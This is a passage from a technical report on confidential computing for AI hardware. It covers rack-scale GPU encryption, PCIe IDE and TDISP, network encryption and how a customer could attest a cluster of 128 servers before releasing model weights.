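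NVIDIA's reference design for protected containers is stricter. Its *Release Notes*, which cover the B200, require a multi-GPU VM to have every GPU in the server. *Supported Platforms* adds the B300 and extends the rule to single-GPU use. This conflicts with the driver, which allowed several single-GPU VMs on Hopper in August 2025. The rule probably reflects what NVIDIA has tested for this container software, since Phala's results show that the hardware can be divided further.

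Under the container rules, a customer whose model fits on two B300s still has to take the whole server. An operator can divide the server as Phala did and charge for two GPUs, but this falls outside the container design NVIDIA supports. Customers would also need to know that no two VMs share a link key, and NVIDIA has not documented that.

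## What stands in the way of protecting a rack or several servers?

The largest models need more than the eight GPUs that NVIDIA's confidential mode can join in one server. An NVL72 rack puts 72 GPUs on one NVLink fabric, and networks connect thousands of servers for training. To protect a rack, many separately booted computers must all belong to the same protected domain. Protecting traffic between servers poses a more basic problem, because network cards normally read GPU memory directly and confidential mode blocks this.

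### Which racks have a confidential mode?

NVIDIA sells three racks of this size, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs.

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin rack in January 2026. VentureBeat described it as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, and NVIDIA calls it a unified security domain on its product page. Confidential computing support for the Blackwell racks followed on 21 October 2026. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA extended its support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs, while Google Cloud extended its own to A4X Max, a service that runs on GB300 racks. The server maker Supermicro also advertises the GB300 rack in *Secure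 AI*.

The technical documents cover less than the announcements. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes don't cover racks, and neither does version 1.0.0 of its support table for protected containers, which lists only AMD and Intel CPUs. These documents may lag behind, but a customer planning a deployment needs tested combinations of firmware, drivers and operating systems.

| Rack | Confidential mode announced | Documented | In customers' hands |
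|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | October 2026, under the name Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not in the release notes or container table above | The rack is in use, but confidential use is unconfirmed |
| GB300 NVL72 | October 2026, including support at Google Cloud | Not in the release notes or container table above | The rack is in use, but confidential use is unconfirmed |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | Described on a product page, without a tested configuration | Google's service was due in Europe in November 2026, but confidential use is unconfirmed |

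Google's Vera Rubin service, A5X, is due to launch in November, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Customers who rent such a rack may not get confidential mode. NVIDIA's announcement described A5X as bare-metal instances and listed confidential VMs with Blackwell GPUs as a separate product.

"Bare metal" means the customer rents the whole machine and runs an operating system directly on it, without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA launched a confidential version in October. Sina reports that it combines hardware isolation, attestation and access control, and that Cohere plans to use it. The provider still owns the building and the management controllers, so attestation has to show that the machine started only the customer's software.

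The bare-metal option probably matters for the Grace racks because Grace cannot run the kind of confidential VM that protects NVIDIA's x86 servers. Its Arm Neoverse V2 cores lack Arm's equivalent of TDX and SEV-SNP. Something else must protect the CPU's memory, and it is unclear from the October announcement whether Grace encrypts that memory against someone who taps it.

### Eighteen computers on one fabric

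A Blackwell NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, two CPUs and its own operating system. Nine more trays hold 18 NVSwitch chips, and every GPU has one link to each switch chip. VentureBeat gives the NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell GPU and 3.6 for each Rubin GPU, so Rubin's encryption circuits have to handle twice as much traffic.

In an eight-GPU server, one confidential VM has an encrypted session with every GPU. A VM cannot span trays, so in a rack at least 18 systems each control a few GPUs. If a GPU in one tray has to send partial results to a GPU in another, the two need a shared key, but neither tray's software has a session with both. A machine that issued keys for the whole rack would be a valuable target for attackers. As with the eight-GPU server, NVIDIA has not published how it sets up these keys.

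Software on a compromised tray would have access to the plaintext on the tray's four GPUs. If the model used tensor parallelism across the rack, those four would also receive the combined results from all 72 GPUs. The user therefore needs good evidence that no tray is compromised.

Programs on different trays also need a way to share GPU memory. NVIDIA's IMEX service lets one operating system export a piece of GPU memory and another import it over NVLink. In a confidential rack, IMEX would have to run inside the protected software on each tray and check the identity of each requester. Otherwise, the operator could add its own machine and request access to a customer's memory.

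An x86 server connects the CPU to the GPU over PCIe and copies data through a bounce buffer between the VM's private memory and the GPU. Grace and Vera CPUs instead use NVLink-C2C, a much faster link that lets the GPU work directly on the CPU's memory. Copying everything through a bounce buffer would waste most of that speed. NVIDIA says NVLink and NVLink-C2C let the Vera Rubin rack perform nearly as well with encryption as without it, but its product page does not explain how the rack controls which CPU memory a GPU may read.

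The wiring in a rack is also easier to reach than the wiring in a single server. NVLink runs between the trays of a Blackwell rack through thousands of copper cables and their connectors, whereas tapping the links in a Hopper server would probably mean modifying a circuit board. This weakens one of NVIDIA's arguments for leaving Hopper's links unencrypted and makes encryption more important at rack scale.

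### Dividing the rack among tenants

Few customers need all 72 GPUs all the time, so operators divide the rack into partitions. Fabric management software, which the operator normally runs, programs the switches so that GPUs in one partition can reach only each other. As in a Blackwell server, encrypted links should keep a false route from exposing data, but the GPUs also need a trustworthy list of the other GPUs in their partition. An operator who can add a GPU to a partition must not also be able to obtain a key for it.

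Partitions also change as customers come and go. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 describe two modes. In the default mode, for multiple tenants, a GPU has to reset when it moves to another partition. Confidential tenants need this reset because it wipes the GPU. The "trusted" mode lets GPUs move more freely, presumably without a reset. Despite its name, this mode has no obvious connection to trusted execution environments, and it looks better suited to a rack with a single owner.

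According to the same notes, the fabric can keep working with less bandwidth after one switch tray fails or is removed. Losing one tray of nine would reduce total bandwidth by about 11%. This helps reliability, but it also makes removing part of the fabric routine maintenance. In a design that trusts its switches, as Hopper's does, every replacement tray would need to pass attestation before it carried data. With encrypted links, the customer does not need to trust the replacement.

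### Why the network card cannot reach the GPU

On an ordinary server, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read data from GPU memory over PCIe and send it to another machine, where a second card writes it into a GPU. The CPUs only set up the transfer. But the GPU's firewall treats the network card as another outside device. The host controls the card, so letting it into the compute protected region would give the operator a way to copy the weights. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode.

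*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the detour that remains, from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and on to the other GPU. If the VMs also encrypt the network traffic, the full path looks like this:

1. The first GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The driver in the first confidential VM decrypts the data into private memory.
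3. The VM encrypts it again with a network key and places it in shared memory, where the network card can fetch it.
4. The second server's card puts the ciphertext in that server's shared memory, and the second VM decrypts it.
5. The second VM's driver encrypts the data with a key for its own GPU and puts it in another bounce buffer.
6. The second GPU's copy engine fetches and decrypts the data.

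The data goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption, mostly on the CPUs. The VMs also cannot use pinned memory, which RDMA software normally relies on because the operating system will not move it.

### Forty gigabytes of cached state

This detour adds a lot of overhead when a service splits the work of running a model across servers. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic cores busy. It then generates the answer token by token, at a speed limited mostly by how fast the GPU can read its memory. Large services often run the two phases on different servers to tune each one separately. The first server then has to send the second its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every prompt token that the model reuses to generate the answer.

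For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this cache takes about 328 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a prompt of about 122,000 tokens needs 40 gigabytes. The encrypted path between CPU and GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in the B200 study's transfer tests, so moving the cache would take 4 seconds. If the server had a 400-gigabit-per-second network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, direct RDMA would take 0.8 seconds.

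The four-second figure is calculated because the study did not measure transfers between servers. It assumes all stages of the detour run at the same time on different pieces of the cache. If the stages ran one after another, the two encrypted PCIe transfers and the network transfer would take 8.8 seconds. The same study reports a much lower rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second in another test. At that rate, even the overlapping version would take over 11 seconds.

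Each GPU's secure session uses about one CPU core for encryption, and increasing the number of CPU threads from one to 16 slowed transfers to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Spreading the cache over several GPUs speeds up the transfer because each GPU has its own session. With 5 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, the transfer could take half a second, though eight network cards with direct RDMA would need only a tenth of a second.

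Serving software can also hide some of the delay by sending the cache for one layer while the GPU computes the next. A long prompt may take several seconds to process anyway, so the user might barely notice the remaining delay. The lower transfer rate would still limit how many long prompts each GPU could hand over per minute.

Training is harder because the exchange repeats at every step. In data-parallel training, each server has a copy of the model, works on different examples and then averages its gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) with the other servers' gradients. For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradients total 140 gigabytes. A ring all-reduce over many servers requires each server to send nearly twice that, or about 35 gigabytes for each of its eight GPUs. This takes 3.5 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.7 seconds at 50. The real difference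 could be larger, because an all-reduce sends and receives at the same time and both directions may compete for the same CPU core.

Some ways of dividing a model avoid most of this traffic. In pipeline parallelism, one server runs the first layers and sends only their final output to the next server. For the same Llama model, that output is 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt, which takes less than 2 milliseconds to send at 10 gigabytes per second. An operator who needs several confidential servers today is better off keeping tensor parallelism inside each server and using pipeline parallelism between servers. This helps with models that don't fit in one server, but data-parallel training still requires exchanging gradients.

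### Admitting a device to the confidential VM

The proposed remedy would let a confidential VM check a PCIe device and then treat it as part of the VM's own protected environment. It relies on two standards from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the link with AES-GCM. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a VM takes possession of a device and the conditions for using it.

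IDE can protect a single link or a longer route through PCIe switches. Protecting the longer route is useful in AI servers, where a GPU and a network card often share a switch. The switch can read each packet's address, which it needs for routing, but not the data inside.

On the CPU, a trusted component called the TEE security manager acts for the VM. On Intel processors this is the TDX module, and on AMD processors it is firmware on a separate security processor. The host still asks for each step, but cannot fake the result:

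1. The security manager opens an SPDM session with the device and obtains its certificates and measurements.
2. It gives the device and the CPU's PCIe port the keys for IDE, and the link starts encrypting.
3. The host assigns the device, or one virtual slice of it, to the VM. The security manager tells the device to lock its configuration.
4. The VM reads the device's evidence and a report of the locked configuration. It can refuse the device at this point without having exposed anything.
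5. If the VM accepts, the security manager lets the device access the VM's private memory and tells the device to start.
6. If anyone changes the locked settings later, the device enters an error state and stops handling trusted traffic.

Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The host normally programs the IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach, so both versions also have to control the IOMMU. Intel has the TDX module manage the relevant address tables. AMD checks the device's requests against the same ownership table that protects a VM's memory from the host.

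Once the VM has accepted a GPU this way, the GPU can read private memory directly, so the driver no longer needs a bounce buffer. Hardware on the link does the encryption that one CPU core does now. If the VM also accepts a network card, the GPU could in principle open its firewall to that card, which could make direct RDMA possible again.

The network card would then handle plaintext, so its firmware would become part of the trusted computing base. This is a real drawback, because the card accepts packets from other machines and its firmware is complex. The user would have to check the card's measurements as well as those of the CPU and GPU.

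### How much of this works

| Part | State of support |
|---|---|
| Linux | Version 6.19, from February 2026, added device authentication and IDE set-up, first for AMD. It left the hand-over of a locked device to a VM for later versions |
| CPUs | AMD designed SEV-TIO for its EPYC 9005 generation, and Intel brought TDX Connect to Xeon 6 |
| GPUs | NVIDIA has promoted Blackwell as TDISP-capable since 2024, but its drivers have continued to use bounce buffers |
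| Network cards | A direct path needs a TDISP-capable card alongside the GPU, and the B200 study in June 2026 had no such combination |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* used a server with a Xeon 6 processor, B200 GPUs and Linux 7.0.9. All were recent in June 2026, but the server still used bounce buffers. The paper calls TDISP a future direction because the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for that system. Even when a server's CPU and GPU both advertise TDISP, the server can't use it unless the CPU firmware, the hypervisor, the VM's operating system, the GPU driver and the network card all support it.

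### Three flaws in the IDE standard

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (December 2025) disclosed three flaws in the standard itself. They concern how a receiver handles authentic packets that arrive in the wrong order or at the wrong time, and none of them breaks AES-GCM.

| Flaw | How it works | What could happen |
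|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | The receiver lacks a check that would catch certain reordered packets | It uses old data as if it were current |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A read request times out and its label is used again, so a late reply can match the new request | It accepts the wrong data, perhaps from another security context |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A device moves to a new VM before the link has cleared old packets or changed keys | A write from the previous VM takes effect in the new one |

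AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges and local access. A low score makes sense for an ordinary server, where such an attacker already controls the machine, but in confidential computing the attacker may be the operator, who has both from the start. The attacks still look difficult, and they are more likely to directly cause stale or misplaced data than to give the attacker a copy of the weights.

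AMD says the PCIe flaws may affect its EPYC 9005 processors. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* lists certain Intel Xeon 6 processors as affected, including the 6700P-B and 6500P-B series. CERT Coordination Center's notice lists NVIDIA as "not affected" but gives no reason, so NVIDIA's GPUs may implement IDE safely or may not have been using it. Existing NVIDIA servers protect GPU traffic with session keys and bounce buffers, and their security does not depend on IDE.

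PCI-SIG has published a correction for PCIe 6.0 and drafted a change that adds protection against reordering. Versions 6.5 and 7.1 will include this change, and makers of PCIe 5 systems can adopt it too. Customers must wait for their suppliers' firmware. The operating system may not detect an attack at this level, so a verifier that accepts TDISP devices should require corrected firmware on both ends of the link.

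### Encryption on the network

IDE protects data only as far as the network card. This matters little today because data goes through the VM, which can encrypt it before it reaches the card. Direct RDMA would bypass the VM, so something else would have to encrypt the data before it reached the network.

The standard for InfiniBand, a common network for AI clusters, does not include encryption. It uses keys to control which machines may communicate and which memory they may access, but these keys are more like passwords than encryption keys, and they are sent unencrypted. In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit weaknesses in these keys to access memory without authorisation. In *sRDMA* (2020), an earlier design by the same group, the network card authenticates and encrypts each RDMA message.

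Existing standards can encrypt RDMA over Ethernet, and many network cards accelerate them in hardware. MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately, so every switch along the way decrypts the data and has to be trusted. IPsec can encrypt data all the way from one card to the other, which suits a network run by a hostile operator much better.

Newer open standards include encryption from the beginning. Ultra Ethernet, an Ethernet-based design for AI and scientific clusters, has an optional security layer in version 1.0, from June 2025. If every pair of cards had its own key, a cluster of 1,024 servers with eight cards each would need about 33.6 million keys, so Ultra Ethernet lets a group share one secret from which the cards derive the keys they need. One compromised card then exposes the whole group's traffic, as with a shared NVLink key.

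UALink is the open counterpart to NVLink and connects up to 1,024 accelerators. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack, built around UALink and Ultra Ethernet, as the main alternative to NVIDIA's design. UALink's first specification, from April 2025, defines optional encryption and authentication between accelerators, so the switches do not need to read the data. Customers cannot tell from the specification alone whether a particular rack uses encryption, or whether the keys are out of the operator's reach.

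Another option would keep the network card out of the trusted computing base. The first GPU could encrypt data for the second and leave it in the unprotected part of its own memory, so the card would carry only ciphertext. The GPUs would have to agree on keys across servers, and NVIDIA's driver would have to allow RDMA for that part of memory. The GPUs' copy engines would also have to encrypt and stage all of the data, the kind of work NVIDIA avoided on Hopper's NVLink for performance reasons. For weights that a state might try to steal, the smaller trusted computing base could be worth the lost speed.

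### Sealing off the accelerators

*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou et al., 2020) proposed a rack-scale TEE called HETEE before any commercial GPU had a full confidential mode. HETEE puts a rack's accelerators in a separate, tamper-resistant box, and the accelerators themselves need no security features.

A security controller in the box sets how the PCIe switches connect the accelerators. For ordinary work, it connects them to the rack's servers. When a customer sends a confidential job, the controller disconnects some accelerators from the servers, connects them to a protected environment inside the box, and wipes them after the job. Code and data arrive encrypted, and the controller attests to the customer that the environment is genuine. Inside the box, the data can travel as plaintext because the servers have no route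 to it.

On ResNet152, an image-recognition network, HETEE reduced throughput by at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training. The network has only about 60 million parameters and fits easily on one GPU, so the result is weak evidence of the overhead for a trillion-parameter model, which would keep the links between accelerators busy at every layer.

HETEE resembles Hopper's Protected PCIe mode on a larger scale, since both isolate a group of accelerators and trust the links inside it. HETEE's box adds physical protection that Hopper's servers lack, but that protection must withstand an operator who may have the box for years. Sealing a whole rack would also make cooling and repairs difficult, because an NVL72 rack uses more than 100 kilowatts and technicians regularly replace its parts. A sealed box would suit a small pool of accelerators better than a rack whose switch trays are designed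 to be removed while it runs.

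## How could a user verify a whole cluster?

Encrypting the links in a cluster protects data only if the right machines hold the keys. Suppose a customer rents 128 Hopper servers, each with one confidential VM, eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. Every VM, GPU and switch can produce a signed report, so there are 13 reports per server and 1,664 in total. Even if all of them are valid, the cluster could still be unsafe. Some reports might be out of date, or a GPU's report might come from a different machine than the one about to receive the weights. The operator might also have wired the devices differently than it claims, or added a 129th server that can get the keys too.

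*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the IETF, distinguishes the verifier that checks individual parts from the one that checks how the parts fit together. It explains the need for both by comparing the problem to inspecting a car. Even if all the wheels are genuine, a car with only three should not be trusted, and a fifth is acceptable only as a spare.

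### What users can already check

Intel's combined check of a CPU and its GPUs covers at most eight GPUs per request, so checking the 1,024 GPUs in the example takes at least 128 requests. Intel describes this check for CPUs and GPUs but not for switches, which carry plaintext on Hopper.

NVIDIA's verifier for Protected PCIe mode does cover the switches. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the order of its checks:

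1. It counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing.
2. It collects the GPUs' reports and checks them.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. It checks the topology, meaning that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement.
5. It sets the GPUs to their ready state.

The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* uses one nonce for all eight GPUs and another for the four switches. Users cannot change the policy files that determine what passes. Google Cloud's attestation interface also has an entry for eight Hopper GPUs with four switches.

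This works well for one server, but the tool doesn't compare servers, so running it on all 128 gives 128 separate results. Because the tool runs inside the VM, a remote user also needs the CPU's quote to know that the genuine tool produced those results.

### Keeping the evidence fresh

If a verifier takes five minutes to collect evidence from 128 servers, the first server's evidence is five minutes old when the last server's arrives, and the first server may have changed in the meantime. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is always possible and that a verifier can only limit the age of the evidence to one it accepts.

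They describe three ways to establish that age. Machines with trustworthy clocks can sign a timestamp, but many TEEs have no clock and would have to rely on the host's. The verifier can send nonces, as NVIDIA's tool does. Or a separate service can regularly send all participants the same new identifier, called an epoch ID, which each machine includes in its evidence.

Epoch IDs suit a large cluster because the verifier does not have to store a nonce for every item. However, an operator who controls the network could delay the IDs and make the verifier accept evidence from before a machine was compromised. Nonces seem the better choice here, since even a separate 32-byte nonce for each of the 1,664 items would take only 53 kilobytes.

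A training run may last for months, so a single check at startup is not enough. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a system that repeats the check. Their company, Manifold Labs, rents out GPU servers that belong to anonymous providers. Each VM must answer a new challenge about every 72 minutes to remain eligible for work.

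Repeating the check can reveal that a GPU has left confidential mode or that its firmware is no longer acceptable. It is much less useful against an attacker who exploits a bug in running software, because the CPU's measurements in this system cover the boot chain, whose hashes stay the same after such an attack.

### Does this GPU serve this VM?

Binding is proof that a particular GPU serves a particular confidential VM. NVIDIA's GPU reports do not identify the VM, and attackers have already exploited this gap by using a report from another GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A fresh nonce does not close the gap, because an attacker's machine can forward the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return the signed report as if it came from its own GPU.

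If the VM is honest, the driver's session keys provide a form of binding, because a GPU that the host swaps in cannot decrypt the traffic. But the remote user learns about this binding only through the VM. If an attacker has compromised the VM or can forge its quote, the GPU's report gives the user no independent evidence of where the data will go.

The Manifold Labs system puts the GPU evidence and details of the server into the user data field of the CPU's quote. Patidar and colleagues call this a single cryptographic proof. On Intel's hardware the field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of that material. An attacker can no longer swap the GPU report without invalidating the quote. But the quote shows only that software in the VM had the report, not that the GPU was attached to the VM.

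Other proposals try to prove that evidence comes from one physical machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) stops an operator from combining evidence from several machines by linking the VM's quote to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how a machine started. The infrastructure provider vouches for this component, so the user has a source of trust besides the CPU maker.

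*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a secret key that differs from machine to machine. One TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce with the key, and the application's TEE tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the two TEEs derive different keys and decryption fails. Extending this to an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU would require a secret that both could derive.

TDISP would provide the strongest link to the GPU, because the CPU's security manager would authenticate the attached device itself. Gu and colleagues describe it as a future direction for NVIDIA's GPUs.

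| Approach | What it ties together | What remains open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU evidence inside the CPU quote | The GPU report and the VM that presents it | A compromised VM can present a borrowed report | In Manifold Labs' system |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The VM and a physical machine | The GPU needs its own link to that machine | Research design |
| *PRA-TLS* | TEEs on one machine | The GPU lacks the shared secret | Research design |
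| TDISP | The VM and the attached GPU | The user must trust more CPU and GPU firmware | Standard exists, but NVIDIA's drivers don't yet use it |

Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are also working on a common format for the result. The draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, includes an optional field that indicates whether all components are provably bound to each other, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer could refuse to release a key unless the value is "true", but the verifier still needs a way to determine whether the components are bound. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out tensor parallelism on the servers in the example.

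### Combining evidence from 128 servers

A lead node could collect the evidence from all the others. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a router with several slots, each of which attests to its own state. Only the main slot communicates with the outside verifier, passing on the other slots' evidence and adding its own statement about the layout of the whole router. The same arrangement also works for several connected routers, which is closer to a cluster.

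In the example, each VM could act as the lead for its eight GPUs and four switches, and one VM could act as the lead for all 128 servers. That VM could relay all 1,664 items or check them itself and send only the results. Relaying gives the user more to process, but a lead that checks the evidence could report false results. Even with relaying, the user has to trust the lead's description of the layout. Richardson and colleagues still list how the items in such a collection are bound together as unspecified.

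Alternatively, the VMs could check each other. 128 VMs form 8,128 pairs. If each VM in a pair checked all 13 items from the other's server, the cluster would do 211,328 checks instead of 1,664. This mutual attestation avoids relying on a single powerful verifier, but the user still needs someone to confirm that the group contains the right 128 servers.

A central verifier does each check once and then gives the VM a certificate that the others accept. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe such a system for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across many machines. Its central verifier runs in confidential VMs of its own:

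1. A new VM creates a key pair, and the verifier sends it a nonce.
2. The VM returns a signed report that covers the nonce and its public key. On a GPU server, the GPU evidence is included.
3. The verifier checks the signatures, the minimum firmware version and the measurements, which must be on an approved list.
4. It issues a certificate for the VM's public key. Other members accept encrypted connections only from holders of such certificates.
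5. If the VM needs the key to the weights, the verifier forwards the request and the evidence to the customer's key service.
6. The key service checks the evidence again and encrypts the weights' key so that only this VM can read it.

In the recommended setup, the central verifier therefore never receives the key that decrypts the weights. Someone who stole the verifier's signing key could admit false members to the cluster, but could not use that key to decrypt past traffic.

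C8s runs several copies of the verifier, so one failure does not stop the service. An existing copy gives a new one the signing key only after checking the new copy's attestation report. If all the copies fail, current cluster members keep working until their certificates expire, but new members cannot join.

The central verifier looks like the most practical design for a cluster of this size. It concentrates trust in one program, but the customer can inspect that program and keep the final decision over the weights.

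### Wiring and extra members

Wiring matters most where data travels as plaintext. In a Hopper server, a GPU or switch in the wrong place could receive readable data, so the topology check is part of the protection. Between servers, the VMs can encrypt all traffic, so if the operator connects a cable to the wrong machine, that machine gets only ciphertext. The customer then needs to know who has the keys, and the network layout matters mainly for speed.

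An approved list of software is not enough to answer that question. If the operator starts a 129th server with the approved VM image, its measurements will be correct, and a verifier that checks only measurements would admit it. This is convenient for a service that adds servers when demand rises, but an operator who has found a way to break into one particular machine could add that machine and wait for it to receive the weights.

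Manifold Labs gives each VM its own disk key and ties the VM to the network address from which it first attested. This makes it harder to move a copy of the VM elsewhere, but the provider may control the network behind that address. A legitimate address change also makes the VM permanently inaccessible.

A customer could instead keep a list of the 128 machines and their devices. The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA includes a field identifying the physical CPU platform, and Intel's results include an identifier for each GPU. The verifier could require 1,024 different GPU identifiers to catch an operator who presented the same GPU twice. In C8s, the customer's key service could enforce the list because it receives every request for the weights.

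### When 1,664 checks have to pass

Suppose each of the 1,664 items passes with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is 0.999¹⁶⁶⁴, or about 19%, and on average between one and two items fail. For a 99% chance that all of them pass, each item could fail only about six times in a million.

The 0.999 is hypothetical, but it shows how much depends on the policy for failures.

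| Policy | Kind of failure | Chance of starting with 128 verified servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any item fails | Any | 19% |
| Retry each failed item once | Temporary, and independent each time | 99.8% |
| Retry each failed item once | Persistent | 19% |
| Keep four spare servers and use any 128 that pass | Persistent | 97% |

Both kinds of failure occur. Intel warns that the nonce can expire during delays at NVIDIA's service and advises customers to build in retries. A retry with a new nonce would fix this failure. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a persistent failure in which one GPU firmware measurement does not match. Rebooting from inside the VM does not fix it, but fully stopping and restarting the VM does.

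In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a Google Cloud customer, lripoll96, documented the same fault on an H100. The wrong value was identical on 19 February and 2 March 2026. The signatures, nonce and certificates were all valid, so repeating the request would have produced the same mismatch.

A sensible policy would retry after a timeout, remove and cold-start a server after a mismatch, and refuse a GPU with a revoked certificate. Retrying before the job starts does not help an attacker, because repeated checks do not make a forged signature valid. Ignoring a mismatch would be dangerous, even though mismatches are usually harmless, because the customer would no longer know which firmware was running.

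Retries become riskier once the servers have the keys. With a check every 72 minutes, the example cluster would have about 33 failures a day. Stopping the job at each failure would make training nearly impossible, but letting a server that fails keep working while it retries would give an attacker that time too. The verifier could pause that server's work and withhold new keys until the server passes.

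### Firmware updates and replacement parts

Firmware updates break the assumption that GPUs fail verification independently. If the verifier lacks reference values for a new GPU firmware version, all 1,024 GPUs fail together. The customer should therefore approve the new version before the operator installs it. While the operator updates servers in groups, the verifier has to accept both versions, even if the old one has a flaw that the update is meant to fix.

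In C8s, each VM's certificate expires, and the VM must attest again to get a new one. Removing the old firmware from the approved list therefore excludes outdated servers as their certificates expire. If all 128 certificates expire at the same time, a mistake in the new list could stop the whole job, so the customer would do better to stagger the expiry times.

A failed GPU causes a different problem. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that the hardware stays fixed after the initial check, and it requires systems to block new GPUs during operation and perform full re-attestation after a change. On Hopper, NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* requires all eight GPUs and four switches for its verifier, so the server cannot continue with seven GPUs and pass the same check.

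The practical solution is to replace the whole server in the job. Training software regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint, which the VMs can encrypt before storing it. A spare server attests, receives the keys and loads its part of the checkpoint. The other 127 VMs can keep running, although the training software has to set up its connections again.

The customer also needs to change any keys that the old server shared with the others, because the customer can't tell remotely whether a server is dead or the operator has disconnected it but kept it running. Changing the keys prevents the old server from reading later traffic, but it doesn't remove the weights already in that server's memory.

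### Which problems have a solution?

| Problem | Within one Hopper server | Across 128 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh evidence | Deployed, with nonces | Deployed for individual servers at Manifold Labs. A shared epoch for the whole cluster is only a design |
| GPU serves this VM | Deployed as a software link. Hardware binding is only a design for NVIDIA's GPUs | The same, repeated on every server |
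| Switches and wiring | Deployed in NVIDIA's verifier | Neither a deployed tool nor a complete design, but VM-to-VM encryption removes most of the need |
| No extra members | Deployed for the fixed set of eight GPUs and four switches | C8s controls which software joins. A fixed list of machines is only a possible policy |
| Replacement during a run | Neither, if the VM has to keep running | A design: attest a new server and restore a checkpoint |

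A Blackwell NVL72 rack would need fewer checks per GPU because encrypted NVLink removes the switches from the trust boundary. Its 72 GPUs and 18 tray systems would produce at least 90 items to check, and at the same hypothetical failure rate, all of them would pass 91% of the time. But NVLink keys would also have to go only to the GPUs on the verifier's list of members, and NVIDIA has not published how a customer could check that.

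## How do other chip makers and private AI clouds approach the problem?

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a confidential VM on the CPU. Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, worked with Microsoft on an accelerator that doesn't need one. Apple and Google instead built whole private AI services, in which the user's phone checks the first server and relies on that server to check the rest.

### Graphcore's accelerator

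*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of security extensions for Graphcore's GC200 chip. The chip has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 megabytes. All of this memory is on the chip, so data in use never crosses an exposed wire. The extensions take up less than 1% of the chip. Graphcore finalised the design in 2020, before NVIDIA's Hopper, but the researchers tested ITX only on a development board and wrote that a product would need significant further work.

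The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). It generates its own secret the first time it starts, and even the manufacturer never learns it. With NVIDIA's GPUs, customers have to trust that the company kept no copy of the device's secret.

A training job with several data owners works like this:

1. The model developer compiles and encrypts the training program on its own trusted computers. Each data owner encrypts its data with its own key.
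2. They upload the ciphertext to the server, and the host asks the CCU to start a TEE.
3. The CCU puts the chip into trusted mode, wipes its memory and measures its configuration. The host can no longer reach the chip's memory or registers, and the only way out of this mode is a reset that wipes the chip again.
4. The CCU signs a report that covers the chip, the job and the identities of the parties. Each party checks the report and sends its keys, encrypted so that only the CCU can read them.
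5. The CCU loads the keys into encryption engines between the PCIe link and the cores. A small loader on each core then fetches that core's part of the program.
6. The chip trains the model and encrypts the result for the recipients named in the job.

Code and data arrive in frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame includes a 16-byte initialization vector (IV) and a 16-byte authentication tag, which together take up about 3% of a full frame. The engines check the tag and decrypt the frame at the full speed of the PCIe link. They accept any IV, so software on the core computes the next expected IV and raises an alarm if a different one arrives. This catches a host that replays or reorders frames.

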